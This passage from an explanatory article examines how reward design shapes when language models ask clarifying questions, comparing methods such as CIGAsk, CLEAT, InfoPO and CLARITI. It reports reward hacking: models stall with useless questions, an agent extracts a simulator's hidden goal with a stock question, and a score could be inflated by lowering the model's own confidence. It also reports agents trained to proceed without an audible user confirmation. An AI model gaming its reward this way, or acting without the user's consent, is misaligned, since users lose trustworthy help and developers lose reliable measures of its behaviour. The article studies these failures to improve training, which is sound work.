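This is the best evidence that a charge can reduce needless questions and keep useful ones. It doesn't show that a charge stops hedging, because wrong answers carried no penalty to hedge against. A developer could also try stating *w* in the prompt, but when Mohamadi and colleagues did that for abstention, their model adjusted only weakly.

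### Making the model finish

Because a charge per question barely reduces deferral when the wrong-answer penalty is large, the remedy is to change how the episode ends. One option is to deduct some amount *u* if the model is still asking at the turn limit, as *When and What to Ask* does with its deduction of 2.0. If one question is enough to reach the limit, deferral then beats answering when

*p* < (*w* − *u* − *c*) / (1 + *w*)

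At *w* = 4 and *c* = 0.1, without the deduction, deferring beats answering when confidence is below 78%. A deduction of 2 lowers that threshold to 38%.

The other option is to require an answer, as the self-play method does after one question. The program could disallow questions on the last turn and score whatever the model says, so that a useless question only lowers the reward by *c*.

A penalty for asking questions can still fail if the training algorithm discounts later rewards, because delaying a loss makes it smaller. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses *w* = 9, and each turn of delay shrinks the final reward by 5%. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, answering now has an expected reward of −5. Asking a useless question first, with a penalty of 0.1, raises this to −4.75 − 0.1 = −4.85, so the model gains by stalling. Not discounting later rewards removes the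 problem.

A forced answer is also bad for the user when the model has asked every useful question and is still only 40% sure, because it has to guess and will be wrong more often than right. Letting the model say "I don't know" on the last turn, for a score of 0, avoids this, but allowing abstention again brings back the risk of collapse that Che and colleagues identified.

### Who sets the price?

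One objection to any charge is that nobody knows how much a question burdens the user. The same person may resent a question while driving and welcome it at a desk, but developers have to set the charge during training, before either conversation takes place.

With a steerable model, the user or the app can state the cost of a question when the conversation starts, so training doesn't have to fix it. LookOut similarly let users set their own thresholds. Since the choice between asking and answering depends on a single ratio, one control running from "just answer" to "check with me first" would be enough, though the system would still need to convert the control's position into a number. The self-play researchers suggest inferring the costs from users' preferences or feedback, but leave this to future work.

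A question budget is easier to understand than a penalty on every question. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated household robots that could ask a set number of questions without penalty and lost reward for each additional one. Robots with larger budgets completed more tasks and asked more questions. But each budget needed its own training run, and the penalty did not always keep robots within budget. When the budget equalled the minimum number of questions needed, the robot still asked 2.6 times that many, perhaps partly because it also earned reward for useful questions. *PACT* instead enforces a daily limit while the robot is in use.

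Setting the penalty for questions somewhat too low or too high does limited harm. Suppose the wrong-answer penalty in training matches the real harm of an error, and training deducts 0.1 for a question whose real burden on the user is 0.2. A model that follows the reward asks only when the reply is worth more than 0.1, so a needless question leaves the user worse off by less than 0.1 on average. If training deducts 0.3 instead, the model skips some questions it should ask, but each would have benefited the user by at most 0.1 on average.

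Misjudging the harm of an error can be much worse. A wrong figure does the user filing a tax return 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. For that user, a question just short of the 5-point threshold at *w* = 1 and *c* = 0.1 is worth almost 1, nearly ten times the burden of answering it.

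## Does rewarding only useful questions remove the incentive?

Rewarding questions only for what the user's reply changes removes the incentive to ask useless ones, but not the incentive to hedge. A large penalty for wrong answers can still make the reward for a slight improvement exceed its value to the user. The methods also don't prevent all unnecessary questions. In CIGAsk, the version that gave the best answers still asked questions in response to a quarter of the clear requests.

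### How CIGAsk scores a question

CIGAsk, the method of Li and colleagues, rewards information gain, which is how much the user's reply raises the probability given to the correct answer. A frozen model, meaning one that training doesn't change, reads the conversation twice, once with the reply and once with the reply removed. The gain is

log *P*(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

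In the accounts example, suppose the frozen model gives 73,260 a probability of 40% without the user's reply, "2019", and 90% with it. The gain is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.4, or 0.81. The training program multiplies this by 0.3, so the question earns a reward of 0.24. If the request had already stated the year, the same reply would give a gain close to zero. A misleading reply gives a negative gain. The program keeps the gain between −0.5 and 2, so a question can earn at most 0.6.

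Because the formula uses logarithms, it measures ratios. A reply that raises the probability of a right answer from 50% to 100% has a gain of 0.69, and so does one that raises it from 1% to 2%, which leaves the model wrong 98% of the time. With the shop game's penalties, a question has to raise that probability by at least 5 percentage points to be worth asking, and the second question raises it by only 1.

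### The bonus for ambiguous requests

Information gain can only score questions the model asks, so Li and colleagues add a bonus to teach the model when to ask. The bonus depends on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous. On an ambiguous request, the model gets 0.30 if it asks at least one question and loses 0.30 if it doesn't. On a clear request, it loses 0.30 for asking and gets no bonus for answering directly. The final answer scores between 0 and 1 based on how closely its words match the correct answer, so *w* is zero.

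The model never sees the labels, so it has to estimate the probability *a* that a request is ambiguous. The average bonus is 0.6*a* − 0.3 for asking and −0.3*a* for answering, so asking earns the higher bonus when *a* is above one third. If asking also raises the score of the final answer by 0.5 on ambiguous requests, the threshold falls to 21%. If the reward had included an extra 0.30 for answering clear requests directly, the threshold from the bonus alone would have been one half. Li and colleagues don't derive these thresholds, but they follow from the published reward.

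Researchers tested each part of the reward by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. Before reinforcement learning, the model never asked a question.

| Reward | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Outcome and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
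| Outcome and label bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The version with the best answers also asks the most needless questions. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. At that share, about 61% of the conversations in which this version asks a question begin with a clear request. Adding information gain to the label bonus made the model ask questions about roughly 34 more ambiguous requests in the test set and roughly 150 more clear ones.

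The answer score does not penalize questions. If being asked questions reduced the user's benefit by 0.2 in each conversation where it happened, the version with information gain but no label bonus would do about as well as the full method. If the reduction were larger, that version would do better than the full method.

Information gain alone barely changed how often the model asked, probably because of how the training algorithm assigns credit. The algorithm compares each question's gain with the average gain of the other questions in the group, then divides by their spread. This makes better questions more likely and worse ones less likely, but the effects cancel out over the group. If only one rollout contains a question, that question gets no credit for its gain, however large. Information gain therefore influences what the model asks, but whether it asks at all depends on the rest of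 the reward.

Results from a smaller model show how much the wording matters. When the reward included the label bonus but not information gain, the model asked questions about as often as it did with both, but its answers after asking scored close to zero.

The 26% figure may not be typical of the reward. When Li and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 in the same way, it asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. For Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 71.2% and 4.4%. When the bonus was 0.10 or 0.50 instead of 0.30, the rates on clear requests were 17.5% and 18.8%. The models trained with these two bonuses also gave worse answers than the one trained with no label bonus, which is hard to explain except by large differences between runs, and each figure comes from a single run.

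### Why the scoring model is frozen

Li and colleagues also let the model in training calculate its own information gain. It then asked questions on only 23.3% of ambiguous requests and 9.8% of clear ones, and its answer score fell to 0.607, lower than with outcome reward alone. They attribute this to the score for a question shifting whenever the model changes. A model could, for instance, raise that score by becoming less sure of the right answer when the reply is missing, without asking better questions.

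Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, found the opposite for a different measure. They estimate a question's value by comparing the average task score when the agent asks it with the average when the agent carries on from the same point as it normally would. A small network learns to predict this value, and when the researchers stopped updating it partway through, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

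The two results are compatible. In *CLEAT*, the value comes from how well the agent completes the task, so the agent can't raise it just by changing its own probabilities. The value still changes as the agent learns, because a better agent may make more use of a reply or no longer need it.

*CLEAT*'s measure is also the closest to the break-even formula. In one example, an agent chooses between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but can't affect the choice, so the question has no value. Asking whether the user has an arrival deadline can settle the choice.

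In tests with a small Qwen model, *CLEAT* had the highest average score in all ten settings. On IN3, the collection of vague and clear agent tasks, its decision about whether to ask was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. This figure combines the vague and clear tasks, so it doesn't show how often the agent asked needlessly.

Even this measure leaves an incentive to hedge. If the task score deducts *w* for a wrong answer and *c* for a question, the value of a question is (1 + *w*)(*q* − *p*) − *c*. This is positive whenever *q* − *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *w*), so a large penalty for errors still rewards questions that bring small improvements the user may not want.

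### Rewarding a change in behaviour

Other methods reward a question when the user's reply changes what the model does, whether or not the change is an improvement. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the agent's next message or action after the reply and calculates the log probability the agent assigns to each token, first with the reply and then with the reply replaced by "No information found." The question's reward is the average difference between the two.

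This measure doesn't need a correct answer, so it can score every turn of a long task. Kong and colleagues prove, for an idealised version, that an agent can't reliably work out what a user wants without accumulating a minimum amount of this reward. With two equally likely meanings and a 95% success rate, the minimum is about 0.49. The proof doesn't show that collecting more of the reward leads to success. When they trained a small Qwen model on this reward alone, its average score across their benchmarks fell slightly, from 0.326 to 0.319. When they included the task reward, the model scored 0.481.

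A reply can also change an answer from right to wrong. Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, train a model to ask questions about photographs, such as where a picture was taken when the user wants to know the season. One part of their reward gives 0.5 if the reply changes the final answer and deducts 0.3 if it doesn't. A question therefore earns 0.5 even when the reply turns a correct answer into an error, and loses 0.3 when the reply confirms a correct guess. Other parts of the reward partly offset this by comparing the question with one that a person has approved.

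#### Broad questions and long replies

A model could try to exploit *InfoPO*'s measure by asking "Could you tell me more?" and getting a long reply that changes its next message in many ways. To test for this, Kong and colleagues examined the 10% of turns with the highest information reward. Of these, 58.8% asked for a particular detail, such as an order number, and 12.4% were generic open questions.

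The result depended on how *InfoPO* combined the rewards. It reduces the weight on the information reward when the rollouts in a group have different task scores, and increases it when the scores are similar. Without this adjustment, 32.3% of the top turns asked for a specific detail and 31.2% were generic questions. Conversations also grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5.

A possible weakness of the adjustment is that it gives information the most weight whenever rollouts score alike. This happens when every rollout fails, which is when the agent most needs another signal, but also when every rollout succeeds because the agent already handles the request well. The test wouldn't detect needless questions when every rollout succeeds, because asking for an order number the agent could have looked up would still count as asking for a particular detail.

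### CLARITI's staged rewards

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, avoid measuring the effect of each reply during training. Their model, CLARITI, reads a report of a software fault and writes a set of questions for the user before a separate coding agent starts work. Running the coding agent to score every set would take too much computation, so a language model judges the questions on four qualities:

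- Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions, either in the same set or about other reports.
- Answerability is the share that a complete version of the report could answer.
- Relevance is highest for the kinds of information that most affected the coding agent's success in earlier tests, such as error messages.

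The reward is the average of the four scores. The judge applies them in order, and a set that fails one stage earns nothing and doesn't go on to the next. The order matters because a model could easily get a high answerability score by asking for facts the user has just given, but the non-redundancy stage rejects those questions first.

The table shows results on 250 reports with missing information:

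| Source of questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI before reward training | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Complete report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5, then a leading model, while asking 41% fewer questions. The number of reports whose faults they fixed differed by only three. CLARITI's reward has no explicit penalty for asking questions, but averaging has a similar effect because adding a weak question to a good set lowers the score.

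CLARITI still wasted most of its questions. Only 37% asked for information that was missing from the short report and present in the complete one, about the same share as for GPT-5. CLARITI can refrain from asking, as it did for one report where GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer. But every report in the test lacked information, so the results don't show how often CLARITI would question a user who had supplied everything.

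### When users are hard to hear

Simulated users usually reply clearly and completely. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the replies less reliable by replacing some sentences with the word "inaudible". In the harder version, each sentence had a 40% chance of being replaced. The agents talking to these users had to use software tools to make bookings or handle retail orders.

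The researchers tried adding 0.1 to the reward when an agent made a repair, such as asking for missing information. In one version any repair earned the bonus, and in the other the agent had to recover something the user had said. Neither version raised the success rate. On 100 new booking tasks with unreliable users, the differences from an agent trained without the bonus ranged from −1.4 to +1.4 percentage points, all within the margin of error. The agents didn't make repairs more often either.

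The bonus gave the agent a learning signal different from the task reward's in only 6.6% of rollout groups in the first version and 1.9% in the second. In the first version, 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions that followed the user's opening message and weren't repairs.

Bao and colleagues then tested how much asking a question at a particular moment changed the reward. They took 150 places in conversations where a useful detail seemed to have disappeared and continued each conversation in several ways. Restoring the lost text raised the reward by 11.0 points. Asking the user once to repeat it raised the reward by 4.5 points, while asking every time something was inaudible raised it by only 1.3. An audit later found errors in how the researchers had selected some of these places. In the 105 correctly selected places, restoring the text raised the reward by 11.8 points and asking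 once raised it by 3.0.

Another method worked better than rewarding repairs. The agent writes down what it knows before each step, and the training program compares steps from different rollouts that reached the same situation. On the booking tasks, a small model trained this way, with no bonus for asking questions, succeeded 76.8% of the time with unreliable users, compared with 72.0% under ordinary GRPO.

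Training can also remove questions that protect the user. On retail tasks, the reward depended only on whether the shop's database was correct at the end. When the user's "yes" was inaudible, the agent went ahead anyway 18% of the time before training and 78% of the time after training with reliable users.

### Earning credit without a useful question

The simulated user is the easiest part of these rewards to exploit. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that learned to keep asking, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" Each time, the simulator revealed the next part of its hidden goal, so the agent earned a high information reward without working out what it needed. The researchers fixed this by giving the simulator stricter instructions during training.

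*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses similar rules in its test of questioning. Its simulator deflects vague questions, reveals only the details the model asks for, and gives no further credit when the model asks for the same detail again.

A simulator may not follow its instructions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) audited a simulator that had been instructed to give one detail at a time. It gave two or more hidden details in 31% of its replies to one of the two trained assistants and in 20% of its replies to the other. The assistants had at least raised the right topic in nearly every case, so the researchers concluded that they weren't simply exploiting the simulator.

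A simulator that reveals the answer is a bigger problem for information gain. If the user replies "73,260", the frozen model becomes almost certain of the correct answer, and the question earns a higher reward than one that only gets the year. In the mathematics tasks of *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), for example, the simulator has the correct answer, and only its instructions keep it from revealing or hinting at that answer. It may say which step is wrong, so an assistant could still make progress by submitting guesses. It is safer to give the simulator only what a real user would know, as CIGAsk does.

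An unreliable simulator can also make good questions look useless. When Li and colleagues used a smaller model to simulate the user, its reply fitted the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. The model trained with this simulator asked questions on 46.2% of ambiguous requests instead of 87.3%.

Ambiguity labels can also lead to rewards for useless questions. CIGAsk's label bonus doesn't depend on what the model asks, so on an ambiguous request even "Could you provide more context?" earns 0.30 instead of losing 0.30. *When and What to Ask* reduces this problem by checking questions against a list of missing details, but someone has to write the list. Labels also reflect what annotators consider ambiguous, which may differ from what changes the answer. If the company had reported the same figure in both years, an annotator might still label the request ambiguous, and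 the model would earn the bonus for a question that couldn't change the answer.

Li and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with a measure of how much the model's sampled answers disagree. This would avoid the annotation, but like a confidence figure, it would not distinguish unclear requests from hard ones. The bonus could then teach the model to ask the user questions when a request is clear but the model finds it hard.

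### Telling a hedge from a needed question

Two checks together could separate hedges from needed questions. They are proposals, not published tests.

One way to check whether questions are useful is to withhold the reply. A tester takes conversations in which the model asked a question and continues each in two ways. In one, the model gets the reply and then answers. In the other, the tester goes back to the point before the question and makes the model answer immediately. If accuracy is the same, the questions were needless. Small improvements are hard to detect, though. With independent samples, reliably detecting a rise from 80% to 85% takes about 900 conversations of each kind.

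A developer can use the same idea in training by making every reply to the model's questions blank. Questions then provide no information, so if each one is penalized and every episode ends with a scored answer, asking can only lower the reward. If the model still learns to ask, it must be getting rewarded for the question itself.

To find out why the model asks, the developer has to raise only the wrong-answer penalty, *w*, and watch the ask rate, because withholding the reply doesn't show the reason. The developer would train copies of the same starting model at *w* = 0, 1 and 4, with the same requests, simulator and deduction for asking, *c*. If *c* = 0.1, then at all three penalties the reward favours a question that raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. The reward favours a question that raises the chance by 3 points only at *w* = 4, so that question is a hedge.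 A question that doesn't raise the chance at all should disappear at every penalty.

Every episode in this test should end with a scored answer, or the ask rate may rise because the model is putting off answering. The algorithm shouldn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so can cancel the change in *w*. Each penalty also needs several training runs, given how much CIGAsk's results varied.

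| | Ask rate rises with the penalty | Ask rate stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The reply improves the answer | A hedge that may still be worth the user's time | A needed question, if the improvement justifies the interruption |
| The reply makes no difference | A needless hedge | Over-asking with another cause |

If needless questions increase with the penalty, the developer can lower the penalty, deduct more reward for each question, or help the model recognise clear requests. If they stay the same, changing the penalty won't help, and the developer should look for a reward bonus for asking, a simulator that reveals too much, or training examples with too many questions.
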